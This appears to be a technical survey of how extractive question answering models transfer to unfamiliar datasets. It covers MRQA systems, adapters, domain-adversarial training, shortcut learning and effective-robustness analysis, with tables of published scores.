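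Adding paraphrases did not help XLNet-Large on unfamiliar data. The model scored 68.1 on Split II's development questions without paraphrases, and between 65.6 and 67.5 in the twelve paraphrase settings that Longpre and colleagues report. The three settings that used "hard" weighting had the lowest average. The largest in-domain gain was 0.4 points. SearchQA and TriviaQA benefited most, but they were also the two datasets that transferred worst.

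Back-translation had helped an earlier reader on SQuAD, and Longpre and colleagues saw small gains with BERT-Base. They suspect that a large pre-trained model already handles different wordings of the same sentence, and that six datasets supply enough variety. With distant supervision, a reader can score badly on an example because the label is wrong, so the "hard" weighting may also have given wrong labels more weight.

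### Extra tasks, mixtures of experts and ensembles

Takahashi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2019) combined several methods in *CLER*, Fuji Xerox's system, and measured them one at a time. They started with BERT-Large and trained it on both question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The two tasks share the BERT layers but have separate output layers, and each counts for half of the combined loss.

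They then added a mixture of experts, a layer made up of 12 small networks. A gating network reads the whole input and assigns each expert a weight, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

Y = Σᵢ G(X)ᵢ Eᵢ(X)

where X is BERT's output, Eᵢ(X) is the output of expert i and G(X)ᵢ is its weight. The idea is that experts will specialise in different kinds of question, and that the gate can describe an unfamiliar dataset as a blend of familiar ones. An additional penalty discourages the gate from relying on a few experts for everything. Finally, the team trained three copies from different random starting points and added up their start scores and end scores, a simple form of ensemble.

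| System | In-domain F1 | Split II development F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Official BERT-Large baseline | 77.9 | 58.7 |
| The team's own BERT-Large | 78.5 | 60.5 |
| With language inference | 79.3 | 61.2 |
| With mixture of experts | 79.2 | 62.0 |
| Ensemble of three | 80.2 | 62.7 |

The largest single gain out of domain, 1.8 points, came from re-implementing the baseline. Takahashi and colleagues attributed this to a setting in the learning-rate schedule. The three methods in their paper added 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 points. They also chose the single model in the fourth row as the best of three on the same development questions, which could explain part of its gain.

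Baidu's team got the opposite result with language inference. Li and colleagues first trained their BERT model to also predict masked words in passages from several sources, such as web search results, which raised F1 on Split II's development questions from 66.4 to 67.5. Adding language inference as well lowered F1 to 66.9, and adding the task of judging whether a paragraph contains the answer lowered it to 66.8. Li and colleagues suggest that the MRQA training data is already so large that further labelled tasks add little. Neither team published repeated runs, so differences of half a point in either direction may be noise.

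The evidence for ensembles is more consistent, although the gains are small. Li and colleagues tested whether models with different pre-training complement each other better than copies of the same model. They paired XLNet with ERNIE 2.0, a Baidu model whose pre-training tasks include predicting named entities and the order of sentences. The pair scored 69.7 on Split II's development questions, and an ensemble of four XLNet models scored 69.6. XLNet with a BERT model scored 70.0, and all three kinds together scored 70.4. Two different models did as well as four similar ones, which was useful because every submission had to run on one graphics card within a time limit.

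### Hiding the dataset: domain-adversarial training

A model trained on six datasets can learn patterns that hold in only one of them, such as where SQuAD's annotators tend to end an answer. Domain-adversarial training tries to prevent this by making the model's internal representations look the same whichever dataset an example comes from. Lee, Kim and Park (2019) used it for the entry from 42Maru and Samsung Research, described in *Domain-agnostic Question-Answering with Adversarial Training*.

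They added a second network, the discriminator, which receives BERT's output vector for the opening marker, h, and guesses which of the K = 6 training datasets the example belongs to. The training involves three losses, each averaged over the training examples. The first is the ordinary question answering loss, which is low when the reader gives high probability to the correct start and end:

L_QA = −[log P(correct start) + log P(correct end)]

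The discriminator's loss is low when it identifies the correct dataset l:

L_D = −log P(l | h)

The adversarial loss applies to the reader. It measures how far the discriminator's guesses are from a uniform distribution U, which gives each dataset a probability of one sixth:

L_adv = KL(U ‖ P(· | h)) = Σₗ (1/K) log[(1/K) / P(l | h)]

Training alternates between updating the discriminator to reduce L_D and updating the reader to reduce L_QA + λL_adv. If the discriminator gives every dataset the same probability, L_adv is 0. If it gives 0.95 to one dataset and 0.01 to each of the others, L_adv is about 2.05. Lee and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.01, so even in this case the penalty adds only about 0.02 to the reader's loss.

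Fisch and colleagues reported that the gain on the twelve held-out datasets was 1.9 points for BERT-Base and 0.4 for BERT-Large, with improvements on nine of the twelve. On Split II, BERT-Base gained 4.6 points on DuoRC, 3.6 on TextbookQA and 2.1 on DROP. Its score was almost unchanged on RACE and fell by 0.4 points on RelationExtraction and 0.8 on BioASQ.

These gains may not come from the adversarial training. Lee and colleagues compared their system with the official baseline, which was built with different software. They say their own version of the baseline scored differently but don't report its scores. Takahashi and colleagues gained 1.8 points just by re-implementing BERT-Large, about as much as the adversarial system gained over BERT-Base. A fair test would run the same code with and without the discriminator.

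The method also has a weakness, because the discriminator receives only the vector for the opening marker, while the reader picks its answer from the vectors of the passage words. The reader could learn to keep information about the dataset out of the marker's vector and still use it in the word vectors.

Lee and colleagues report two ideas that failed. When an answer occurred several times in a passage, they trained on the occurrence whose sentence was most similar to the question instead of the first occurrence. This helped on some datasets and hurt badly on others. They also tried meta-learning, treating one training dataset as an unseen test set in each round, but it was slow and did not improve the scores.

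### Keeping the datasets apart: single-dataset experts

Friedman and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in 2021, modelling the differences between datasets instead of hiding them. They gave each training dataset its own small set of parameters, called an adapter, which sits between the layers of a shared RoBERTa-base model. The adapter design they used adds about 1.8 million parameters to the model's 128 million.

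The shared model and all six adapters first train together, with each example passing through the adapter for its own dataset. The shared model is then fixed while each adapter continues training on its dataset alone. Each adapter can therefore train for as long as its dataset needs, whereas training on an ordinary mixture has to stop at the same point for every dataset, which suits some better than others.

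An unseen dataset has no adapter of its own, so Friedman and colleagues averaged the parameters of the six trained adapters. The averaged model had an F1 of 63.5 on the Split II datasets, compared with 62.1 for the same RoBERTa model trained on the mixture in the usual way. It scored higher on all six of these datasets, with the largest gain on DuoRC, from 63.0 to 66.9. In-domain, where each dataset has its own adapter, average F1 rose from 81.6 to 82.2.

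The joint phase is essential. When Friedman and colleagues trained six adapters separately on a frozen RoBERTa model and averaged their parameters, F1 on Split II dropped to 42.7. Separately trained adapters are probably too different to average.

### Adapting to a known target

All the methods so far are forms of domain generalisation. Someone who wants to use a question answering model on legal contracts or medical notes usually has some of the texts and can label a few questions, so they can use domain adaptation instead. Scores from adaptation are not comparable with the MRQA ranking.

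The advantage of a better starting model can shrink with more target data. With 16 labelled examples from each Split II dataset, the adapter model of Friedman and colleagues was 1.4 points ahead of the model trained on the ordinary mixture. The lead fell to 1.1 points with 64 examples and 0.4 with 256.

Yue, Yao and Sun (2022), in *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering*, trained a BERT reader on SQuAD and adapted it to the MRQA versions of NewsQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. For each target dataset they used 1,000 labelled questions, all the training passages and a set of machine-written questions. A text-generating model, trained on SQuAD and then on the 1,000 labelled questions, wrote a question for each passage and answer it was given.

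Many generated questions are poor, and a common remedy is to keep only those that an existing reader answers correctly. But this also discards difficult questions, from which the reader could learn the most. Yue and colleagues instead trained a second BERT model to estimate how useful each question is:

1. The estimator assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each question in a batch of 80, and the program keeps each question with that probability.
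2. The reader trains briefly on the questions it has kept.
3. The program measures how much the reader's EM on the 1,000 labelled questions has changed. This change is the estimator's reward, and the estimator learns to give higher values to selections that raise EM.
4. The reader returns to its original state and the next batch begins, for 2,000 rounds.

The trained estimator then scores all the generated questions, and the reader trains on the top 60 per cent. The table gives F1 for each target.

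| Training data | NewsQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 56.2 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| With 1,000 target questions | 59.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| With all generated questions | 60.7 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| With the selected 60 per cent | 61.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| Full target training set | 64.6 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 70.3 | 71.7 |

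The 1,000 human-labelled questions brought the largest gain, 6.1 points on average. The generated questions added 2.0 points, and selecting among them added another 2.0. More than half of the gain from selection came from TriviaQA, and the gain on each of the other three datasets was between 0.6 and 1.7 points.

The method also uses more information than 1,000 labels. Yue and colleagues assumed that the answer in each passage is given, and they generated as many questions as each MRQA training set contains. The generator therefore appears to have received the answers to all the original training questions, without the questions. Someone with only unlabelled documents would have to choose the answer phrases automatically, which Yue and colleagues acknowledge would make the generated questions worse.

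Another approach assumes that the questions are available but the answers aren't, as in search engine logs. *QA Domain Adaptation using Hidden Space Augmentation and Self-Supervised Contrastive Adaptation* by Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) introduces one such method, QADA. It starts with a reader trained on a labelled source dataset and repeats three steps in each pass through the data.

First, the reader answers the target questions. QADA keeps the answers that the reader assigns a probability of at least 0.6 and treats them as correct labels.

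The second step varies the examples inside the network instead of rewriting the text. For some question words, QADA replaces the word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the word, its synonyms and their synonyms, using random weights that add up to one. "Film" might become 80 per cent "film" and 20 per cent "movie", a point between the two words. For the context, QADA sets a stretch of the hidden vectors to zero after each layer except the last, so that the model can't depend on one part of the passage. It leaves the context's words alone because changing them could shift the answer.

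The third step trains the reader on source and target examples together, with an additional contrastive loss:

L = D(answers in source, answers in target) + D(other words in source, other words in target) − D(answers, other words)

Here D is a distance between two groups of vectors. It is small when vectors from different groups are about as similar to each other as vectors from the same group. Reducing L brings the source and target datasets closer together, as domain-adversarial training tries to do, but without a second network. The last term keeps answers distinct from the words around them, which Lee and colleagues' adversarial loss doesn't do.

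QADA depends on the reader's own answers being mostly right. The reader's probability only compares a span with others in the same passage, so on unfamiliar text it can be high for a wrong answer, which then becomes a training label. The threshold also tends to select questions that the reader can already answer, which is the problem that the value estimator was meant to solve.

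## Shortcuts that BERT-style readers rely on

Domain-adversarial training and single-dataset experts are both based on the assumption that readers learn patterns that hold in only one dataset. Some of these patterns are shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in one dataset without the comprehension the question was meant to require. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about when a magazine first came out. The passage uses different words for the magazine and for its first appearance, so the reader should have to match the two descriptions. But the question starts with "when" and the passage contains only one date, so a reader can answer correctly by returning that date.

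A shortcut raises in-domain scores because the test questions contain the same cue as the training questions. For example, a model may learn to answer "when" questions by picking the only date in the passage, which stops working on a dataset whose passages mention several dates.

Lai and colleagues tested this mechanism on pairs of questions made from SQuAD. They used machine translation to reword each question so that it no longer matched the answer sentence. In the hard version, the passage contained other names or dates that also fitted the question word, and the shortcut version removed the sentences containing them. BiDAF, a pre-BERT reader, had an F1 of 69 on hard questions when trained only on hard questions, but 55 when 90 per cent of its training questions had a shortcut. BERT's score on hard questions also fell substantially. BERT learned the shortcut versions faster, reaching an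 F1 of 90 on its training questions after 250 steps, against 350 for the hard versions. Once a shortcut answers most of the training questions, learning anything harder does little to reduce the training loss.

The researchers had to construct these pairs because no existing dataset marked which questions have a shortcut. A year later, *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) still listed the lack of public test sets for shortcuts as a main concern. Most evidence on real datasets therefore comes from removing information and checking how much of the score remains.

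### Wrong labels, shuffled passages and missing questions

Sen and Saffari corrupted the data for their five BERT-Base readers in several ways. In the first experiment, they replaced the answers to some answerable training questions with random strings of the same length from the same passage, then tested the readers on uncorrupted questions. The table gives F1 on answerable questions only.

| Dataset | Original labels | 10% random | 50% random | 90% random |
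|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 32.1 |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 50.8 | 30.2 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 36.6 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

When 90 per cent of the training labels were random, the SQuAD reader kept 41 per cent of its original score and the Natural Questions reader kept 27 per cent. Sen and Saffari conclude that some questions in these datasets must be trivial to answer.

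A reader could perhaps also reach 32 without any shortcut, by learning from the minority of correct labels. SQuAD has about 87,000 answerable training questions, so roughly 8,700 still had correct labels, and the random labels had no consistent pattern for the model to learn instead. BERT needs few examples to do well on SQuAD. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that training on a random third of the original SQuAD lowered BERT's F1 only from 88.6 to 85.1.

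In the other experiments, the readers trained on intact data and only the test questions changed. The last column gives the score of a simple program that uses no reader. It returns the first person named in the passage if the question starts with "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what".

| Dataset | Original | Shuffled sentences | First half of question | First word only | No question | Entity program |
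|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |

Shuffling the sentences of each passage lowered the SQuAD reader's score by 5 points and the TriviaQA reader's by 20. The SQuAD result is weak evidence of a shortcut, because most SQuAD answers depend on a single sentence, which shuffling leaves intact. A person could probably answer many of these questions from a shuffled passage. The TriviaQA and NewsQA readers' scores fell more, probably because their passages average over 700 words, compared with 120 for SQuAD.

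The Natural Questions reader kept 68 per cent of its score when it received only the first word of each question. A word such as "who" or "when" is not enough to identify the topic of a question, so these answers must come from the passage and the type of answer expected.

The scores with no question are harder to interpret because these versions of the datasets include unanswerable questions. The SQuAD reader scored higher with no question (49.5) than with half of one (36.4), mainly because it got more of the unanswerable questions right. About half of SQuAD 2.0's development questions have no answer, so a reader that never answered would score about 50. The 49.5 is therefore almost no evidence about shortcuts.

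MRQA's versions of the datasets avoid this problem because every question has an answer. In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020), Wu, Moosavi and colleagues trained models on MRQA contexts without the questions. Such a model found the correct answer for 8.8 per cent of SQuAD questions and 38.5 per cent of Natural Questions. Each Natural Questions context is a paragraph that an annotator chose as the answer to a search query, so the most prominent name or date in it is often the right answer.

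### Filler words and negation

A reader that depends on surface cues may also react to changes that don't affect a question's meaning and miss ones that do. Sen and Saffari added "really", "definitely" or "actually" before the main verb of each test question, as in "Who really was the Norse leader". All five readers lost between 2.1 and 6.1 points, with the largest loss on SQuAD.

They also negated the questions ("Who wasn't the Norse leader") but kept the original answers as the reference, so a high score means the reader ignored the negation. The Natural Questions reader scored 68.9, which is 94 per cent of its normal score. The NewsQA reader scored 52.3, or 87 per cent, and the TriviaQA reader 42.0, or 72 per cent.

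The SQuAD reader's score of only 2.0 on negated questions may reflect a shortcut rather than an understanding of negation. Among SQuAD 2.0's training questions, 85 per cent of those with "n't" and 89 per cent of those with "never" are unanswerable, because the crowdworkers who wrote unanswerable questions often did so by adding a negation. The reader could therefore do well by learning that a negative word means "no answer". In the other four datasets, between 6 and 48 per cent of the questions with these words are unanswerable, so a reader can't learn the same rule from them.

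### HotpotQA questions that need only one paragraph

HotpotQA's questions are supposed to require two paragraphs, but a BERT reader that considered one paragraph at a time did almost as well as the best systems of early 2019. Sewon Min and colleagues, who built that reader for *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, also tested people on 200 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph identifies something that the other describes. Graduate students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4. A different group, who did not see one of the two necessary paragraphs, still reached 82.1.

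In one question, the reader must give the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. According to the first paragraph, the reserve protects bonobos, and according to the second, the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can find the answer there without working out which animal the reserve protects.

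Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 needed only one because the irrelevant paragraphs contained no other plausible answer, as in the bonobo example.
- 26 contained more information than necessary, so that part of the question was enough to find the answer.
- 8 were ordinary single-step questions.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The single-paragraph reader did worse on comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first. Its F1 was 54.5 on those that need both paragraphs, which is close to chance because there are usually two possible answers.

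More misleading irrelevant paragraphs did not remove the shortcut. When Min and colleagues replaced the original irrelevant paragraphs with ones that their reader found misleading, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Training the reader on questions with the new paragraphs raised its F1 to 60.1. The reader had therefore depended partly on the kind of irrelevant paragraph it saw in training, but most questions could still be answered from one paragraph.

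Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested models that score each sentence separately. Their better model chose a sentence containing the answer for 57.2 per cent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4 per cent for a random choice. For example, one question asks where the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of has its head office. A reader should first learn that the family runs the Oberoi Group, but the sentence with the answer, Delhi, also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", which is enough to find it. The model scored 88.0 per cent on SQuAD, so combining sentences still seems to matter more in HotpotQA.

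Both studies used the original version. MRQA's version, without the irrelevant paragraphs, gives a reader even fewer wrong names and dates to choose from.

### The position of the answer

A reader can also learn where in the passage answers tend to be. About a third of SQuAD's training questions have their answer in the first sentence. When Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on these 28,263 questions, its F1 was 85.8 on development questions with an answer in the first sentence and 12.1 on the rest.

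This result shows how easily BERT can learn to rely on answer position, but it does not seem to do so when trained on all of SQuAD. After that training, it scored 88.7 on questions with an answer in the first sentence and 88.6 on the others. Answers in the full training set are spread widely enough that position is a poor guide to the answer.

Ko and colleagues could also prevent the shortcut. During training, they replaced the reader's probability p for each position with

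softmax(log p + g · log b)

where b reflects how often training answers occur in that sentence and g is a weight that the model learns for each example. Because b already accounts for the position of the answer, the reader gains less by learning it. At test time, the reader uses p alone. Its F1 after training on first-sentence answers rose from 37.5 to 81.6.

Distance from the question's words is a more persistent cue. *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) measured how far each SQuAD answer is from the nearest word that also occurs in the question. BERT-Base, trained on all of SQuAD, had an F1 above 90 when the answer was one or two words away, and about 82 when it was three or more words away. The distant answers may just be harder. But BERT trained only on answers that follow the nearest shared word had partly learned to look to the right of such a word. Its F1 on answers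 directly before one was 71.6, compared with 92.5 after training on all of SQuAD.

### How many questions have a shortcut?

The share of biased examples in five of MRQA's training datasets ranges from 31.8 per cent in NewsQA to 74.5 per cent in HotpotQA, according to figures that Wu and colleagues calculated in 2020 and Wang and Lee cite in their January 2026 paper on debiasing. Wu and colleagues used four deliberately limited models. One is given only the question word, such as "when", another only the passage, and a third only the sentence of the passage most similar to the question. The fourth is a small, simplified version of BiDAF.

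For each dataset and each of four types of model, Wu and colleagues split the training data in half, trained one model on each half, and used each model to answer the questions in the other half. They count an example as biased if at least one of the four types answers it correctly.

| Dataset | Question word | Passage only | Most similar sentence | Small reader | At least one | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
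| HotpotQA | 26.8% | 18.2% | 56.5% | 45.1% | 74.5% | 6.9% |
| Natural Questions | 47.5% | 38.5% | 51.0% | 38.7% | 64.8% | 23.2% |
| SQuAD | 17.9% | 8.8% | 51.9% | 32.7% | 61.9% | 3.4% |
| TriviaQA | 29.6% | 26.8% | 41.6% | 21.3% | 58.1% | 6.2% |
| NewsQA | 16.2% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 1.0% |

These shares are probably too high as estimates of how many questions a reader can answer without reading. The small reader is given the whole question and passage, so its correct answers may only mean that a question is easy. Finding the sentence most similar to the question is a sensible first step for a person too, and the model still has to pick the right words from it. The share in the "at least one" column can only grow as researchers add more models, and some correct answers will be lucky guesses. A BERT reader may also answer a question properly even though a shortcut exists.

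A dataset's share of biased examples doesn't predict how well a reader trained on it transfers. In the HLTC team's comparison, the reader trained on SQuAD did better on Split II than the one trained on NewsQA, although NewsQA has about half as many biased examples.

Wu and colleagues also tested the limited models on other datasets. The question-word model trained on Natural Questions answered 47.5 per cent of examples correctly on that dataset, but an average of only 12.3 per cent on the six Split II datasets. The passage-only model fell from 38.5 to 8.1 per cent. An ordinary BERT reader trained on the same data fell less steeply, from an EM of 63.7 to 34.0. These shortcuts therefore transfer worse than the reader as a whole, as the explanation predicts, although the Split II datasets may also be harder.

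If shortcuts cause much of the loss, a reader that relies on them less should transfer better. Wu and colleagues trained a BERT reader to imitate the predictions of another reader, giving less weight to examples that all four limited models could answer. After training on Natural Questions, the better of two versions of this method raised average EM on Split II from 34.0 to 36.4. When the reader was trained on all five datasets, the method added at most 1.3 points. Consistent with the shortcut explanation, the method hardly helped when the training data was NewsQA, which has few biased examples, or when the test data was RelationExtraction, where the limited models did well.

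But a gain of 2.4 points is small compared with a fall of 30, and some of it may come from training the model to imitate another reader's probabilities instead of the bare labels. When Wu and colleagues removed this imitation from the other version of their method, the gain on Split II disappeared.

### Annotation conventions and noisy labels

Part of the drop in scores on unseen datasets may come from differing conventions about where an answer begins and ends, rather than from shortcuts. A reader can't have learned the convention of a dataset it wasn't trained on, so it may find the right answer and still lose points for including too many or too few words.

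Annotation conventions can determine whether an answer is a single span. *How Many Answers Should I Give?* (2023) describes annotators marking the answer "scheduled bus service" as two spans, "scheduled" and "bus service". An extractive reader could return only one of them.

Boundary errors were already common in-domain before BERT. *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg, 2018) found that four neural readers picked the correct sentence for 91 to 94 per cent of SQuAD questions but had an EM of only 66 to 72. Some of the difference came from picking the wrong name or number in the right sentence, and some from returning a few words too many or too few.

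Many answers that do not exactly match the reference are still acceptable. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, asked people to compare readers' answers on SQuAD with the reference answers they failed to match exactly, and the raters judged 55 per cent of the pairs equivalent. "Napoleon" scores zero on both EM and F1 when the reference is "Napoleon's", and "secondary school" loses points against "secondary school teachers" even though the question asks what type of teachers are retiring.

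F1 reduces the effect of conventions but doesn't remove it. Sen and Saffari chose F1 because a reader that returns "Charles III" for "King Charles III" deserves some credit. Conventions therefore probably account for more of the loss in Talmor and Berant's transfer grid, which uses EM, than in the MRQA ranking, which uses F1. Bulian and colleagues rated only SQuAD answers, so their 55 per cent can't be used to correct either set of scores.

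Wrong labels are a different problem because they can also lower scores on familiar data. MRQA's training datasets include TriviaQA and SearchQA, which use distant supervision, and their labelling errors both make training harder and reduce the in-domain average. The held-out datasets BioASQ, ComplexWebQuestions and TREC also use distant supervision. At test time, a label that marks the wrong occurrence of the right string does no harm, but a reader loses points when the context supports a different answer or when a converted multiple-choice question has several good answers.

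In the shared task, fine-tuning on Split II's development questions raised the BERT-Large baseline's F1 by 4.6 points on average, which gives a rough idea of how much conventions matter. A reader should be able to learn a dataset's conventions from a modest number of examples. If these questions were enough, unfamiliar conventions had lowered the baseline's F1 by at most about 4.6 points on average. The true figure is probably lower, because the same questions could also teach new vocabulary and new kinds of question. On DROP, where the gain was largest, the reader may have learned more about comparing quantities than about where answers end.

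## Effective robustness: telling better models from more robust ones

A model can improve on unfamiliar datasets by getting better at reading in general, which raises its score nearly everywhere, or by relying less on peculiarities of its training data, which should help mainly out of domain. D-Net beat BERT-Base by 9.4 F1 points on MRQA's training datasets and by 14.0 on the held-out ones. The larger held-out gain may reflect greater robustness, but judging that requires knowing what held-out score to expect from any model that does as well as D-Net in-domain.

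### The distance from a line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) developed a measure for telling better models from more robust ones in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In their example, one model has an accuracy of 80 per cent on a standard test and 75 per cent on unfamiliar images, and another has 90 and 76 per cent. The second model is slightly better on the unfamiliar images, but its accuracy falls by 14 points from the standard test, compared with 5 points for the first.

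To separate the two effects, they plot each model's in-domain score against its out-of-domain score and fit a line through ordinary models. Effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from that line:

effective robustness = observed out-of-domain score − β(in-domain score)

where β(x) is the out-of-domain score that the line predicts for a model with in-domain score x. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if its score drops a lot out of domain.

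The line is fitted on a logit scale. If p is a score written as a fraction,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer, so adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A score of 50 has a logit of 0, 90 has 2.20 and 95 has 2.94. Going from 90 to 95 adds 0.75 to the logit, while going from 50 to 55 adds 0.20. The scale gives more weight to gains on high scores because they are harder to make, and Taori and colleagues also found that lines fitted their data best on it. The prediction is then converted back to a score, so effective robustness is in ordinary points.

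The result depends on which models define the line. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and fitted the line only to standard ones, which had no special robustness training and no extra training data. High effective robustness also doesn't make a model useful. Some classifiers trained to resist small changes to an image averaged 6.7 points above the line on a test with video frames. But those built on ResNet50, a common network, scored 8.5 points lower on that test than a normally trained ResNet50.

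The scores do not always follow a line, either. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that scores followed one closely for many kinds of unfamiliar images, but less closely for some artificial distortions and a set of tissue images.

Effective robustness accounts for differences in difficulty between question answering datasets, but the raw gap between in-domain and out-of-domain averages does not. A dataset's difficulty affects every model's scores, so the line fitted to those scores already reflects it.

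### D-Net's lead in logits

On the logit scale, D-Net's gain over BERT-Base is nearly the same in-domain and out of domain.

| | Split I | Logit | Held-out | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 74.7 | 1.08 | 58.5 | 0.34 |
| D-Net | 84.1 | 1.67 | 72.5 | 0.97 |
| Gain | 9.4 | 0.58 | 14.0 | 0.63 |

If BERT-Base had gained 9.4 points on the held-out datasets too, it would have reached 67.9, which is 4.6 points below D-Net. If it had gained 0.58 logits on both sets of datasets, it would have reached 71.6 on the held-out ones, only 0.9 points below D-Net, so most of D-Net's apparent extra robustness disappears when gains are measured in logits.

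Two systems are not enough to define a line, but the competition had seven systems based on BERT. A least-squares line through them is

logit(held-out score) = 0.902 × logit(Split I score) − 0.575

The table applies it to the four systems that used XLNet.

| System | Split I | Predicted held-out score | Observed | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | 84.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | +0.8 |
| Delphi | 82.3 | 69.2 | 70.8 | +1.6 |
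| FT_XLNet | 82.9 | 70.0 | 70.5 | +0.5 |
| HLTC | 81.0 | 67.5 | 69.0 | +1.5 |

All four are above the line, which could mean XLNet transfers slightly better than BERT. But the BERT systems range from 1.4 points below the line to 1.0 above it, so the four systems' distances from the line are about as large as this scatter. The line also has to extend beyond the best BERT system, which scored 80.2 on Split I. D-Net is close to the line, which fits Fisch and colleagues' view that it was a stronger model overall.

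### Four new test sets for SQuAD

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, compared far more models under a simpler change. MRQA's datasets differ in text, question writers and collection method, but they wanted to change only the text. They repeated SQuAD's collection process, with the same interface and instructions, on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions.

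The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others. The table compares each new set with SQuAD in F1 points. The slope is the average number of points a model gains on the new set for each point it gains on SQuAD.

| New test set | Questions | Average drop for models | Drop for people | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
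| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

Models across the whole range scored close to their original SQuAD results on the new Wikipedia questions. If years of competition on one leaderboard had tuned models to its test set, the most recent models should have lost the most on these questions. SQuAD's test scores are therefore a reasonable measure of in-domain performance.

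The drops on Reddit and Amazon are much harder to explain by difficulty, because human scores fell by only about 3 points. Miller and colleagues also tried to predict the drops from the types of answer, the similarity in sentence structure between question and passage, and the kinds of reasoning required. Each explained at most a small part of the drops.

The slope of 1.36 on Amazon may come from measuring in points rather than from better models being more robust. BERT-Large led an older reader, BiDAF, by 15.5 points on SQuAD (92.7 against 77.2) and by 24.6 on Amazon (80.8 against 56.2). In logits, its lead was slightly smaller on Amazon (1.19) than on SQuAD (1.32). Miller and colleagues found that a line fitted the Amazon scores better on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale, than in ordinary points.

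Individual models can also be far from the line for reasons that have little to do with their general quality. XLNet and its variant XLNet-123 scored almost the same on SQuAD (95.1 and 94.9) but 4 points apart on Amazon (81.7 and 85.7). On the New York Times questions, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of EM, far more than similar models, and replacing unusual characters in the text didn't fix this.

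Miller and colleagues also tested systems from the MRQA competition, which had trained on five datasets besides SQuAD. Delphi scored higher than any SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon and was well above the line, but many of the other MRQA systems were close to it. More varied training data can therefore help, but not reliably. Delphi also differed from many other systems in its pre-trained model and in how it handled negative segments.

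### More than 350 models on 16 datasets

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the same method to a much wider range of models and datasets. They used SQuAD as the in-domain dataset and 15 others as out-of-domain tests. These were the four new SQuAD-style sets and eleven MRQA datasets (all six from Split II, the five from Split I other than SQuAD, and none from Split III).

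The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They included encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, encoder-decoders such as T5, and decoders such as GPT-2 and OPT, which generate text from left to right. Awadalla and colleagues adapted them to question answering in several ways:

- Span fine-tuning adds a layer that predicts the start and end of the answer, as in BERT, and trains the whole model on SQuAD.
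- Prompt fine-tuning trains the model to write the answer as text, without a span layer.
- Parameter-efficient methods, such as adapters, train only a small number of parameters.
- RXF and FreeLB perturb the model's inputs during training to make it more robust.
- In-context learning puts one or four solved SQuAD questions in the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged.
- Zero-shot inference gives the model only the passage and the question.

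The line came from the models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. Most models scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD, and the SQuAD score largely determined the average out-of-domain score. All three types of architecture followed the same line after span fine-tuning. Among the BERT and GPT-2 models, size had no strong relationship with effective robustness. Parameter-efficient training made no noticeable difference compared with training all the weights, and neither did RXF or FreeLB.

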